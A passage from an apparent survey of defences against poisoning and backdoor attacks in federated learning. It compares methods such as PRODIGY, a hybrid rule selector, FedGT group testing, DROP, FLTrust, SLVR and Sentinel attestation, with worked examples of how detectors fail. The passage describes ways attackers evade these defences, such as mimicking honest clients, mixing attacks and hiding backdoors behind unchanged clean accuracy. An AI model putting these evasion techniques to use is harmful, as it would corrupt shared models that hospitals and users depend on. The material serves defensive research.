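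The relationships between updates can also provide clues. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, treat updates that are suspiciously similar as a sign of collusion. Their server multiplies two scores for each client. The first is high if the client's update is fairly close to the others, leaving out its very nearest and farthest neighbours. The second is

$$s_d(k) = \frac{\sigma(N_f(k))}{\lVert\mu(N_f(k))\rVert}$$

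where $N_f(k)$ contains client $k$ and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours, and $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are the standard deviation and mean of their updates. The server drops the $f$ clients with the lowest combined scores and averages the rest, giving more weight to higher scores. Ergisi and colleagues report that this kept models usable in strongly non-IID tests where other robust rules failed.

The score would catch the basic mimic attack, because exact copies have a standard deviation of zero. But the honest client that the attackers copied would also score zero, so the server would exclude it too. Attackers could use this to exclude a client of their choice, such as the only children's hospital. They could also add a little noise to their copies to make them look less uniform. The lower bounds apply to PRODIGY as much as to any other rule, because it calculates its scores entirely from the clients'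 updates.

Real knowledge about honest clients can rule out one of the two explanations. If the operator knew that each kind of data was held by at least three honest clients, two clients sending 5 on their own couldn't both be honest. This is consistent with the theorems, because such knowledge narrows the set of honest clients they allow. The evidence is only as reliable as the operator's knowledge, though, and a rule that no honest client may be unique would label the children's hospital malicious.

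The theorems cover only what the clients send, so they don't rule out using outside evidence either. If an auditor visited the two clients that send 5 and confirmed that their data was genuine, the right answer would be 1.

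## The case for defences that do not depend on knowing the attack

Knowledge of the attack is another kind of evidence from outside the updates, but operators rarely have much of it. What they do know can go out of date, because attackers may change their methods or the number of malicious clients when an attack isn't working. A defence that doesn't need this knowledge is therefore appealing. Such defences are hard to identify, because a threshold, a training set or a choice of tests can depend on the attack as much as an explicit setting does.

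### Informed, uninformed and attack-agnostic defenders

Yue, Jin and colleagues, in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, call a defender attack-aware if it knows something about the attack, such as the number of attackers or their method, and attack-agnostic if it assumes no such knowledge. Their June 2025 revision separates attack-agnostic defenders from both informed and uninformed ones. An informed defender, much like an attack-aware one, knows the number of attackers or their method. An uninformed defender knows neither but relies on hidden assumptions about how attackers behave.

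The trimmed mean shows why the number of attackers matters. For each model weight, the server discards the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0 and the other two, both attackers, send 5,000. With $b=2$ the result is 0, but with $b=1$ one attacker's value remains and the result is $5{,}000/8 = 625$. Setting $b=4$ is also safe, but it uses only two of the ten values and is likely to discard values from honest clients with rare data.

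The table sorts some defences by what they require. DnC ("divide and conquer") finds the direction in which updates vary most and drops the clients that stand out most along it.

| Defence | Knowledge of the attack | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Krum and MultiKrum | Number of attackers | Honest updates lie close together |
| Trimmed mean | Number of attackers | Harmful values are extreme |
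| DnC | Number of attackers | Attackers stand out along one direction |
| Limit on update size | None | Harmful updates are unusually large |
| Trusting the largest cluster | None | Most clients are honest and have similar updates |
| FedSurrogate | None | As for the largest cluster, and the backdoor sits in a few layers |

Detect-and-replace does not depend on knowing the attack, at least in the form that Abacha and colleagues give it. Recruiting new clients would add another assumption. An operator that keeps five trusted clients in reserve can replace at most five attackers, so it in effect assumes there will be no more than five.

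Researchers use "agnostic" more loosely than this. *SkyMask* (2023) has "attack-agnostic" in its title and reports tests with up to 80% of clients malicious, but its server uses a small clean dataset to learn how poisoned updates differ from honest ones. *GShield* (2025) presents its method as needing no prior knowledge of adversaries, no extra clean data and no assumptions about how clients' data is distributed. But it is designed for targeted data poisoning, which is itself an assumption about the attack, and it compares updates with a learned baseline of benign behaviour. The comparison would be less reliable if attackers could influence that baseline.

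### How a threshold can contain knowledge of the attack

Suppose honest updates have sizes between 1 and 3, and a known attack produces updates of size 10. Any threshold between 3 and 10 separates the two groups, so a researcher might choose 6. An attacker that sends an update of size 5 will get through, even though no honest client sends anything so large. The choice of 6 depended on the known attack, even though the server has no explicit information about that attack.

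Abacha and colleagues tuned FedSurrogate's rescue threshold knowing which clients were malicious. Yue and colleagues tried different parameters for every defence they compared and reported the results with the highest test accuracy. This shows each defence at its best, but an operator can't do the same during a real attack because they don't know what accuracy the model would have had with other settings.

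A defence can be easy to tune and still fail against particular attacks. Yue and colleagues cite earlier evidence that centred clipping is stable for limits from 0.1 to 1,000, but it did badly in some of their tests.

A fairer test would choose every setting using one group of attacks, then measure how well the defence works against an attack outside that group. Few of the experiments described so far did this.

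### Learning from simulated attacks

*Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (Wan and Chen, 2021) explicitly relies on knowledge of attacks. The server holds a test set separate from the clients' data and uses it to simulate federated learning under attack. Because the server plants the attackers, the poisoned updates in the simulation are labelled, and it can train a small neural network to recognise them.

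In real training, the server starts from the coordinate-wise median of the updates, $q$, and gives client $i$'s update $x_i$ a score and a weight:

$$s_i = \frac{Q(q)\cdot K(x_i)}{\lVert Q(q)\rVert\,\lVert K(x_i)\rVert}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c s_i}}{\sum_j e^{c s_j}}$$

$Q$ and $K$ are learned. They emphasise the regions of an update where the simulated attacks left traces, so that honest updates score close to +1 and poisoned ones close to −1. With $c=10$, an update that scores −1 gets about two billionths of the weight of one that scores +1. The server removes any client whose weight is less than half an equal share and takes a weighted average of the rest. It can then repeat the process using this average as the new $q$.

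Wan and Chen tested what happens when the simulated attack differs from the one the model faces. They used CIFAR-10 and ten clients, with either a backdoor attack or an attack in which malicious clients reverse the sign of their updates. The table gives results in per cent for four attackers, averaged over three runs.

| Attacks simulated in training | Backdoor success (lower is better) | Accuracy under reversed updates (higher is better) |
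|---|---|---|
| Backdoor only | 13.0 | 59.8 |
| Reversed updates only | 34.2 | 66.6 |
| Both | 38.0 | 44.7 |

The defence worked best when it had trained only on the attack it then faced. It also gave some protection against the other attack, holding the backdoor to 34.2%, compared with 91.0% under plain averaging. Surprisingly, training on both attacks gave worse results than training only on the wrong one. Wan and Chen suggest that learning to detect one attack can cause false alarms under another, which makes the defence more cautious. The differences were small with one attacker, and there were only three runs, but the result casts doubt on whether an operator can prepare for unknown attacks just by simulating more known ones.

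A new version of a familiar attack can also weaken a defence. When Wan and Chen moved the backdoor's trigger to a different part of the picture or changed its spacing, the defence still worked against one or two attackers, but not reliably against three or four. The trained network couldn't distinguish several attackers with the same unfamiliar trait from honest clients whose pictures had a similar object in the same place.

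They also analysed the errors that an unfamiliar attack can cause. Lowering $c$ makes the defence less likely to reject honest clients by mistake. That risk is lowest at $c=0$, but every client then has the same weight, so the rule becomes plain averaging and offers no protection.

Wan and Chen propose retraining the network when a new attack appears and issuing it like a security patch. That works only after somebody has noticed the attack and can reproduce it, and a backdoor may go unnoticed for a long time. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* instead has the server learn a policy for acting on its changing estimates of each client's honesty. This could help when a client changes its behaviour, but the policy may still depend on the kinds of attack used in training.

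### Choosing a defence again every round

Yue and colleagues' hybrid defence doesn't rely on any one rule working against every attack. In each round, the server applies several existing rules to the same updates, which gives it several candidate models. It tests each candidate on a small reference dataset $D_0$ and keeps the one with the lowest loss:

$$f^{(t)} = \arg\min_{f_j}\; R\big(w_t + f_j(\Delta_1,\ldots,\Delta_n);\, D_0\big)$$

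Here $f_j$ is one of the rules, $\Delta_i$ is client $i$'s update and $R$ is the average loss on the reference dataset. The set of rules includes Krum, DnC, the trimmed mean, the median, centred clipping and SignGuard, which removes outliers and keeps the largest group of clients whose updates agree in sign.

Yue and colleagues ran their experiments with 30 clients, up to 40% of them malicious, and every client took part in every round. They used pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and motion data from phones that 30 volunteers wore while walking, sitting or climbing stairs. The motion data is naturally non-IID because people move differently. The reference dataset usually had 100 examples.

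No defence, including the hybrid, was best in every test, but the hybrid avoided the severe losses of accuracy that other defences suffered under some attacks. One such attack pushes the combined update against the direction of honest training without making individual updates unusually large. On the clothing pictures, the hybrid did better against this attack than every other defence when fewer than 30% of clients were malicious. At 40%, only Krum did better than the hybrid.

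A hybrid can beat every rule in its set because different rules work well at different stages of training. On CIFAR-10, the server chose centred clipping in almost 40% of rounds, even though it did badly on its own against some attacks. A larger set of rules generally helped. With only three rules and 40% of clients malicious, the results were sometimes poor.

Without a reference dataset, the server picks a rule at random each round. This sometimes caused a large drop in accuracy, because the server keeps using rules that the attack defeats. But in a few tests, choosing at random worked better than choosing with ten examples. Yue and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where the server picks whichever candidate happens to suit those ten examples. If a model is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points on ten examples, 3 points on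 100 and 1 point on 1,000. In the experiments, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 100 helped in some cases, but a further increase to 1,000 added little.

Yue and colleagues also propose a measure that might help when the server has no reference data. Clients report the overall size of their weights after each local training step, and the server calculates how much these sizes differ between clients. The measure rose with the share of attackers, but Yue and colleagues calculated it from honest clients only, which a real server couldn't identify. It also indicates how strong an attack is without showing which rule to use.

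### Attackers that combine or switch methods

The first version of Yue and colleagues' paper averaged a defence's results over several attacks. This is only a rough substitute for testing against an unknown attack, because every attacker in a given run used the same method throughout. In the 2025 revision, training lasted 100 rounds, and attackers either kept to one method, mixed several or switched between rounds.

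Mixing attacks can defeat a defence that works against each one separately. Yue and colleagues found that FreqFed, which uses the frequency spectrum of the updates to detect attackers, withstood two attacks separately but failed when they were used together. In the split federated learning tests of *HealSplit* (2025), a model trained with the median was 46% accurate under one attack and 69% under another, but 11% under both together.

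Suppose, for example, that a server rejects any update more than two standard deviations from the mean, and that 18 of 20 clients are honest and send 0.

| What the two attackers send | Mean | Standard deviation | What the server rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Both |
| 100 and 100 | 10 | 30 | Both |
| 5 and 100 | 5.25 | 21.8 | Only the 100 |

The huge update stretches the scale so much that the smaller one looks normal. FreqFed and the median work differently, so this doesn't explain their failures, but any test that defines "normal" from the updates may have a similar weakness. The risk could be greater for detect-and-replace, because a malicious client that one attack hides from the detector stays in training and could also be used as a donor.

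The hybrid may recover when attackers switch, because the server chooses a new rule each round. But Yue and colleagues designed an attack with the hybrid's strengths in mind, and in the first version of their paper it lowered accuracy by up to a further 8–10% compared with other attacks when 30% of clients were malicious. In the revision, they report an increase in impact of 5–15%. They conclude that operators shouldn't regard existing defences as secure.

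### What the hybrid still needs to know

Yue and colleagues classify Krum, DnC and the trimmed mean as attack-aware because each requires the number of attackers. All three are in the hybrid's set, and the server often chose Krum on the motion data. The description of the experiments doesn't give the number these rules received. If it was the true number, part of the hybrid's success may be due to information that an attack-agnostic defender wouldn't have. If it was a fixed guess, the results support the claim much better.

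Operators who don't know the number of attackers could include several versions of each rule, such as Krum for two, five and ten attackers, and use the reference dataset to choose between them. They could also estimate the number. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (Yang and Imam, 2025) does this with a variant of Krum called ArKrum. For each client, the server sorts the distances from its update to all the others and removes extreme values. It then splits the list in two at the point that leaves the least variation within each part, and treats the clients beyond that point as attackers. Finally, it finds the client with the best Krum score and averages the updates closest to that client's.

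Yang and Imam tested ArKrum with 100 clients, 48 of them malicious, and in most cases its accuracy was comparable to that of Krum and MultiKrum. This suggests that an operator can sometimes do without knowing the number of malicious clients. But the attackers only sent random updates, added random noise or flipped labels, and none tried to mislead ArKrum's estimate of that number. A few honest clients with rare data can also cause a jump in the distances. The method still assumes an honest majority, which Yang and Imam argue ensures that the median comes from an honest client. However, an honest majority guarantees only that the median lies within the range of honest values, so an attacker can still submit the median value.

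The reference dataset helps the server more than knowing the number of attackers does. Attackers can't alter it, and it can break ties that the updates alone can't. If some rules give 0 and others give 1, as in the first ten-client example, the server can check which model makes fewer mistakes on real, correctly labelled data.

Using a reference dataset makes the defence depend on what the dataset contains instead of on who the attackers are. A kind of picture that makes up 1% of all data has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 randomly chosen examples. If photographs of kangaroos are absent, the server has no basis for preferring a rule that keeps updates from clients who have them. Yue and colleagues left out defences that compare each client with a gradient from reference data, arguing that honest clients with non-IID data also differ from that gradient. Their hybrid compares a few finished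 models instead of judging every client, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* relies on reference data even more. The server measures the loss of each client's model on trusted data, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages those in the low-loss group. The method doesn't require an honest majority or knowledge of how many attackers there are. One honest client is enough in principle, because the model with the lowest loss does at least as well on the trusted data as that client's model. But the method assumes that clients have similar data and that all of them take part in every round. An honest client with unusual data could easily end up in the high-loss group, and, as with FedTrident, always splitting the clients into two groups may exclude honest ones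 even when nobody is attacking.

Neither method can rely on ordinary reference data to reveal a backdoor. The attacks in Yue and colleagues' experiments were all untargeted, so they lowered accuracy in a way that was detectable with 100 clean examples. A backdoor needn't lower accuracy on clean examples. In Abacha and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the undefended model was more accurate on clean pictures than the one FLAME protected, so a server that chose between them by clean accuracy would choose the one with the working backdoor. The hybrid chooses every round instead of at the end, but it could make the same mistake, especially if plain averaging is one of its options, as in one of Yue and colleagues' experiments.

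### When using knowledge of the attack makes sense

Operators sometimes know something about the attack they face. A consortium of ten hospitals that knows and audits its members might reasonably assume that no more than two are compromised at once. It doesn't need the exact number, because the trimmed mean tolerates any number of attackers up to $b$. Setting $b$ too high reduces accuracy somewhat, but that may be an acceptable trade-off for a small group with a credible upper limit. An open network of phones has no such limit if an attacker can create new clients for a dollar each.

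An operator may also know what an attacker would want. Liu and Papadimitratos, for example, could limit their filter to the output layer because they expected flipped labels. A defence against every possible attack would have to search the whole network and would probably miss more attacks or raise more false alarms. Knowing the attack also helped Wan and Chen, whose defence was most accurate when it had trained on the attack it faced.

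Knowledge also saves computing time. Yue and colleagues measured how many seconds each defence took.

| Data | Krum | DnC | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion data | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Clothing pictures | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The hybrid took three to five times as long as either rule alone, although the server could run the rules in parallel. An extra second hardly matters with 30 clients. But Krum, which is part of the hybrid, compares every pair of clients, so it would need about ten thousand times as much computation for a hundred times as many clients.

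The unknown attacker in these experiments may also be unrealistically strong. Of the five existing attacks that Yue and colleagues describe, four require the attackers to know the honest clients' updates or momentum, which attackers would not normally see. Yue and colleagues note that some researchers think such assumptions have exaggerated the danger. An operator that prepares for every attack in the literature might therefore give up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody can carry out against its system.

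A defence that relies on knowing the attack may fail if the operator's assumptions are wrong or the attacker discovers them. The hybrid partly addresses this risk by letting the operator add a rule designed for the most likely attack, using its best estimate of the number of attackers, while keeping the general rules as alternatives. If the estimate is wrong and the specialised rule reduces accuracy, the server should be able to detect this on the reference dataset and use another rule for that round. The operator would need some other test to detect a backdoor.

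## What the operator must be able to see, count and trust

Most of the defences described so far assume that the server can read every client's update and that honest clients are in the majority whenever it compares updates. Many real systems break one or both assumptions. To replace suspects, an operator also needs clients it has reason to trust, and that reason must not depend on the detector that flagged the suspects.

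### What secure aggregation hides

A client's update can reveal a lot about its data, and in some attacks the server reconstructs training examples from it. Secure aggregation prevents this by scrambling each update before it leaves the client. In one common design, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients want to send 3 and 5 and agree on 40, the server receives 43 and −35. It can't recover either client's update from these numbers, but they add up to the correct total of 8.

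The server can't cluster scrambled updates, test them on reference data or copy layers between them. This rules out FedSurrogate, FLDetector and most other detectors in their published form.

Some protocols offer security in a "malicious" setting, but the malicious party may be the server. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), the extra checks stop a dishonest server from giving clients inconsistent information about keys or who is taking part. A client can still submit a poisoned update, and the protocol will add it to the total.

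*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* tried to measure how much worse a detector performs when it has less information. Its server normally uses three signals about each client: the direction of its weights, their size and their effect on validation accuracy. Removing signals left the model's accuracy steady, but the backdoor worked more often and the detector got worse at telling attackers from honest clients. The experiment probably understates the problem, because even the most restricted version used the direction of each client's own weights, which real secure aggregation would hide. The detector also had little accuracy to lose, since in a separate comparison it ranked a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest client 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

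Some methods can limit a client's influence even when its update is hidden from the server. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems in which each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update is below a size limit without revealing the update. A server can also approximate the geometric median by running secure aggregation several times per round. But neither method identifies which clients to replace.

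### Finding attackers from group totals

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) recovers some ability to identify attackers using an idea from medical testing. A laboratory can mix samples from several people and test the mixture, which saves many individual tests if the disease is rare. FedGT's server puts clients into overlapping groups, runs secure aggregation separately in each group, and tests the group totals for signs of poisoning.

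In a small example from the paper, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If there is at most one attacker and the tests are correct, the results mean the following.

| Groups that test positive | Possible attacker |
|---|---|
| Neither | None |
| First only | 1 or 4 |
| Second only | 3 or 5 |
| Both | 2 |

More groups narrow down the suspects further. Because there may be several attackers and the tests can be wrong, the server computes how well each client's innocence or guilt would explain all the results:

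$$L_i = \log\frac{\Pr(t \mid d_i = 0)}{\Pr(t \mid d_i = 1)}$$

Here $t$ is the list of test results, and $d_i$ is 1 if client $i$ is malicious and 0 if it is honest. The server flags clients with a low $L_i$ and continues training without them. Xhemrishi and colleagues assume each test is wrong 5% of the time, and found that the method isn't sensitive to this figure.

The server measures how well each group's combined model performs on 100 validation examples and summarises the weights of the model's last layer in a single number. It then clusters the groups using both values and treats the best-performing cluster as clean. The server will therefore treat at least one group as clean even if every group contains an attacker. This can easily happen, because with five attackers among 15 clients, a random group of four has about an 85% chance of containing at least one.

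The main experiments had 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four, and the server ran the group test only once, early in training. On CIFAR-10, the attackers relabelled horses as deer. The table gives the percentage of horses that the final model classified as deer.

| Attackers | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT | Removing exactly the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
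| 3 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

These are very good results for a server that never saw an individual update, but it had the advantage of judging the groups by their accuracy on horses, the class under attack. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest that a server could find the attacked class by monitoring every class, but 100 examples would include only about ten of each. A backdoor that leaves accuracy on clean pictures unchanged would be even harder to find this way.

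FedGT also removed honest clients. With five attackers, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.5%, compared with 80.5% when the server removed exactly the attackers. Accuracy suffered more on ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion pictures from six imaging systems that the researchers divided unevenly among the clients. When five attackers relabelled melanomas as moles, FedGT reduced the share of melanomas that the model classified as moles from 38.7% to 17.7%. But balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, fell from 60.3% without any defence to 54.9%. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that FedGT flags some honest clients because their unusual data makes the model worse on the test examples. A more cautious version flags only as many clients as the server estimates to be malicious. It kept balanced accuracy on ISIC2019 at 61.4%, but on CIFAR-10 it let the attack succeed 18.6% of the time.

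### The privacy that group testing gives up

With full secure aggregation, the server in these experiments would see only a total over 15 clients. With FedGT it sees eight totals over four clients each, which it can add and subtract to learn more. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the level of privacy depends on the smallest number of clients in any such combination. In the five-client example, subtracting one total from the other leaves a mixture of four clients, and no combination contains fewer than three. The 15-client design gives the same privacy as secure aggregation over four clients.

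This guarantee covers only the group totals, and the server can break it by acting on the result. Suppose the server flags client 2 in the small example and then asks for a total over the other four clients' existing updates. If it adds the two group totals and subtracts this new total, it is left with twice client 2's update. An honest client flagged by mistake could therefore be removed and also have its update exposed. The server can avoid this exposure by having the remaining clients train again before it requests another total.

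Group testing used about twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation, but only in the round when the server ran it. A hospital consortium may accept that, along with the loss of privacy. The consortium could then invite a new hospital to replace a flagged one. It couldn't use FedSurrogate's method of copying layers from a similar client, because the server never has any client's layers.

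### When attackers are the majority in a round

Many detectors need an honest majority among the clients they compare, and an honest majority in the whole pool doesn't guarantee one in every round. If the server draws $C$ clients at random from a large pool with a malicious share $\rho$, the chance that more than half are malicious is

$$\sum_{k > C/2} \binom{C}{k} \rho^k (1-\rho)^{C-k}$$

| Malicious share of pool | Rounds with a malicious majority, 10 clients drawn | At least one such round in 100 | Rounds with a malicious majority, 50 clients drawn |
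|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.5% | almost never |
| 20% | 0.6% | 47% | almost never |
| 30% | 4.7% | 99% | 0.09% |
| 40% | 17% | almost certain | 5.7% |

Some defences fail before attackers reach a majority. Krum's proof covers at most three attackers among ten clients. If 20% of the pool is malicious and each round draws ten clients at random, about 12% of rounds will include four or more attackers.

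A malicious majority is particularly dangerous for detect-and-replace. If six of ten clients are attackers with similar updates, a detector that treats the largest cluster as honest will flag the four honest clients. If the server then replaces part of those four clients' models, it will take the replacements from attackers.

The simplest remedy is to draw more clients in each round. A consortium that includes every member in every round avoids the problem completely. Researchers can hide the problem in tests by fixing the number of attackers per round. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the tests of an earlier defence, FLIP, had four attackers and six honest clients in every round. A real operator can't arrange this without knowing who the attackers are.

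### How DROP handles such rounds

In DROP, the server splits each round's updates into two clusters and suspects the smaller one. It also keeps a penalty score $\pi(c)$ for each client:

$$\pi(c) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \pi(c) + p & \text{if client } c \text{ is in the suspect cluster} \\ \max(0,\ \pi(c) - r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The server leaves out clients with high penalties even when they are in the larger cluster, and it can ban them permanently. An attacker that it caught in earlier rounds therefore stays out even when attackers are in the majority. The penalties can't help in the first few rounds, though, and each round with a malicious majority increases the penalties of honest clients and reduces those of attackers. An honest client that the server suspects in a share $q$ of its rounds will build up penalties over time if $qp > (1-q)r$.

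Finally, the server trains a fresh copy of the model to imitate the average output of the clients that passed, using synthetic pictures from a generator that starts with a small set of clean examples. These pictures are unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger, so the copy should learn the normal task without the backdoor.

Syros and colleagues overstate how often malicious clients are in the majority. When the server draws 20 clients from a pool that is 40% malicious, they calculate that this happens in at least about a third of rounds. The exact figure is 12.8%, or 24.5% if ties count. The expression $(4\rho(1-\rho))^{C/2}$, about 66% here, is an upper bound on the chance that at least half the drawn clients are malicious. Syros and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the chance that fewer than half are, and subtract it from 1. Their result therefore rises as the server draws more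 clients, although the risk falls.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the server drew 25 of 50 clients each round. With 20 attackers among the 50, attackers would outnumber honest clients in about 7% of rounds, or 15 rounds in a run of 200. With 20 attackers and IID data, the backdoor worked 99.6% of the time without a defence and 1.4% with DROP. DROPlet, a lighter version without the final imitation step, reduced it to 0.8%. This suggests that clustering and penalties together can withstand occasional rounds with an attacker majority, but only a test of clustering without penalties would show how much the penalties contribute.

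DROPlet also worked on handwritten characters but failed on CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs, where the backdoor succeeded 99.7% of the time with 40% of clients malicious. The accuracy and attack success listed for DROPlet in that test are identical to those of another defence, so there may be a copying error, but Syros and colleagues discuss the failure as real. DROP reduced the backdoor's success rate on CINIC-10 to 2.4%. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy was only 70.7% with DROP, compared with 84.9% with DROPlet and 86.1% without a defence.

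Non-IID data was a much bigger problem than sampling. In tests with 20% of clients malicious and very few poisoned images, DROP held the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.3% when the data was IID. The rate was 80.6% when the data was slightly non-IID and about 90% when it was more strongly non-IID. DROP did better on handwritten characters, where the rate stayed below 17% even with the most strongly non-IID data.

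### How many flagged clients are honest

If attackers are rare, even a good detector flags more honest clients than attackers. In FedSurrogate's three main tests on CIFAR-10, the highest false-positive rate was 9.1%. The table shows what this rate would mean among 100 clients if the detector also caught every attacker.

| Attackers | Honest clients flagged | Share of flagged clients that are malicious |
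|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.3 | 73% |
| 5 | 8.6 | 37% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 0 | 9.1 | 0% |

Researchers often test with at least 20% of the clients malicious, and most flags are correct in those tests. With one attacker among 100 clients, nine out of ten flags are wrong. At least half would be correct only if the false-positive rate were about 1% or lower. That rate may also change with the number of attackers, as FedSurrogate's probably would.

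Whether to act on a flag depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a flagged client has a 10% chance of being malicious, removing it is worthwhile only if an attacker does more than nine times as much harm as losing an honest client. That may be true of a backdoor in a medical model, but it is less likely for a phone that sends slightly noisy updates. Xhemrishi and colleagues make this trade-off adjustable, and advise prioritising a low false-alarm rate when clients' data differs, so that clients aren't penalised for data that is correct but unique.

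The operator decides how strictly to flag clients, but much of the harm from wrong flags falls on others. A wrongly flagged hospital has used staff time and computing power on training, and gets a model that works less well for its own patients, who have no say in the decision. A phone owner with an unusual dialect may never learn that their messages are left out of the keyboard model's training. The operator may not notice either, because a model trained without unusual clients can score higher on typical test data. A consortium can ask a flagged member for an explanation, but if it uses secure aggregation, it has no individual update to show that member.

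### Trusting the operator's own data

A small, clean dataset on the server gives the operator a source of trust that clients can't alter. FLTrust, from 2020, is an early and influential example. In each round the server trains on its own data to get an update $g_0$, then gives client $i$'s update $g_i$ a trust score $T_i$ and averages:

$$T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i$$

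FLTrust gives no weight to an update that points away from the server's own, and it rescales updates so that an attacker gains nothing by sending a huge one. It doesn't need an honest majority, but it scores every client by its resemblance to the server's data. If the server's update is +1, honest clients whose rare data leads them to send −4 get a score of zero.

A carefully designed backdoor update can also point in nearly the same direction as an honest one. In Syros and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with the fewest poisoned images, the backdoor worked 90.4% of the time with FLTrust and 85.5% of the time without a defence.

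*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* measures how well each client's model does on the server's data instead of comparing directions. Suppose the loss on that data, $f_S$, always differs from the true loss $f$ by at most $\delta$. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest $f_S$, the new model $x_{t+1}$ satisfies

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} f\big(x_{t+1}^{(i)}\big) + 2\delta$$

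where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients and $x_{t+1}^{(i)}$ is client $i$'s model. In other words, the chosen model is almost as good as the average honest one, no matter what the attackers send. The actual method averages all the models in the low-loss group, so this argument explains why it should work but doesn't fully cover it.

The tests had ten clients with IID data, and five of them attacked from round 15. On CIFAR-10, the new method's accuracy was about 65% under each of three attacks, compared with 67% with no attack. Plain averaging fell to between 2% and 32%. MultiKrum, which was given the true number of attackers, matched the new method on CIFAR-10 but fell below 50% on two simpler datasets when attackers flipped labels.

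The server judged clients on a generous reference dataset of about 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, as many as each client had for training and drawn from the same distribution. An operator with such data could train a reasonable model by itself. With a smaller or less representative set, $\delta$ would be larger and the bound on harm would be looser. Neither method can certify a client if the server lacks its kind of data, or rule out a backdoor.

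### Letting clients test each other in secret

Choi and colleagues avoid needing a central dataset by testing each client's model on other clients' private data. Their method, SLVR, uses secret sharing, in which a client splits each number into random-looking pieces and gives them to different computers. It could split 7 into 12, −8 and 3. The computers can calculate with the pieces, and even run a neural network, without any computer learning the original numbers.

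1. Each client shares its update and a small random sample of its training data in this form.
2. For each client, the computers draw a committee of $2m_c+1$ clients, where $m_c$ is the number of attackers. They measure how much the client's model improves on the previous shared model's accuracy, using each committee member's examples.
3. They discard the highest $m_c/2$ and lowest $m_c/2$ of these scores and average the rest.
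4. They drop the $m_c$ clients with the lowest averages and any client whose update is much larger than the median, then reveal only the combined update.

Choi and colleagues tested SLVR with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, against attacks tailored to each defence. After 500 rounds on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 73% with SLVR and 29% with the best of four simpler checks. Against ordinary attacks, such as flipped labels, all the defences did about equally well.

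Clients can also lie in the data they provide for testing. With ten attackers, a committee of 21 has an honest majority even if every attacker is on it, but discarding the five highest and five lowest scores fully protects the average only against up to five attackers. A random committee contains more than five of the ten about 0.5% of the time. With 20 attackers, the committee has 41 members and the computers discard ten scores at each end, but about 12% of committees contain more than ten attackers. SLVR still reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 attackers, in tests where malicious committee members could give each other the highest possible score and honest clients the lowest.

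The test data also stays current. In another experiment, groups of 20 clients switched from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. Checks with fixed reference data rejected all their updates, while SLVR learned the new task. Choi and colleagues had turned off SLVR's limit on update size for this test, since the new updates were unusually large. A single unusual client would still score badly, because most committees would have no data like its own. If one member did, the server might discard that member's high score as an extreme.

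SLVR must be given the number of attackers, and it drops that many clients every round even if nobody is attacking. With 20 clients, a medium-sized network and a slower connection between the computers, its accuracy check took 58 minutes per round, or about 20 days for 500 rounds, although the computers could do much of the work in parallel. The main tests don't cover backdoors, and a backdoored model could pass the accuracy check by doing well on the committee's clean examples.

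The main obstacle to detect-and-replace is that nobody learns which client failed, because the computers multiply a rejected update by a hidden zero. This protects an honest client's reputation, but it also prevents the operator from banning an attacker or finding a suitable substitute for it.

### Certifying the device

Remote attestation checks how a client produced its update instead of judging the update itself. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, which runs a recorder in an area of the device's processor that other software can't tamper with. During training, the recorder logs which steps the program takes and how it uses important variables, such as the training data, weights and gradients. It then signs the log together with the update and a number that the server issued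 for that round, so the client can't reuse an old report. The server accepts the update only if the log matches the expected program.

Sentinel treats honest clients with unusual data fairly, because their program runs the same way as everyone else's. In simulations with 100 clients, it reduced backdoor success to zero in all eight tests, half of which used non-IID data. On Raspberry Pi computers, it increased training time by 9–20% and memory use by less than 1%. Checking a report took the server only a few milliseconds.

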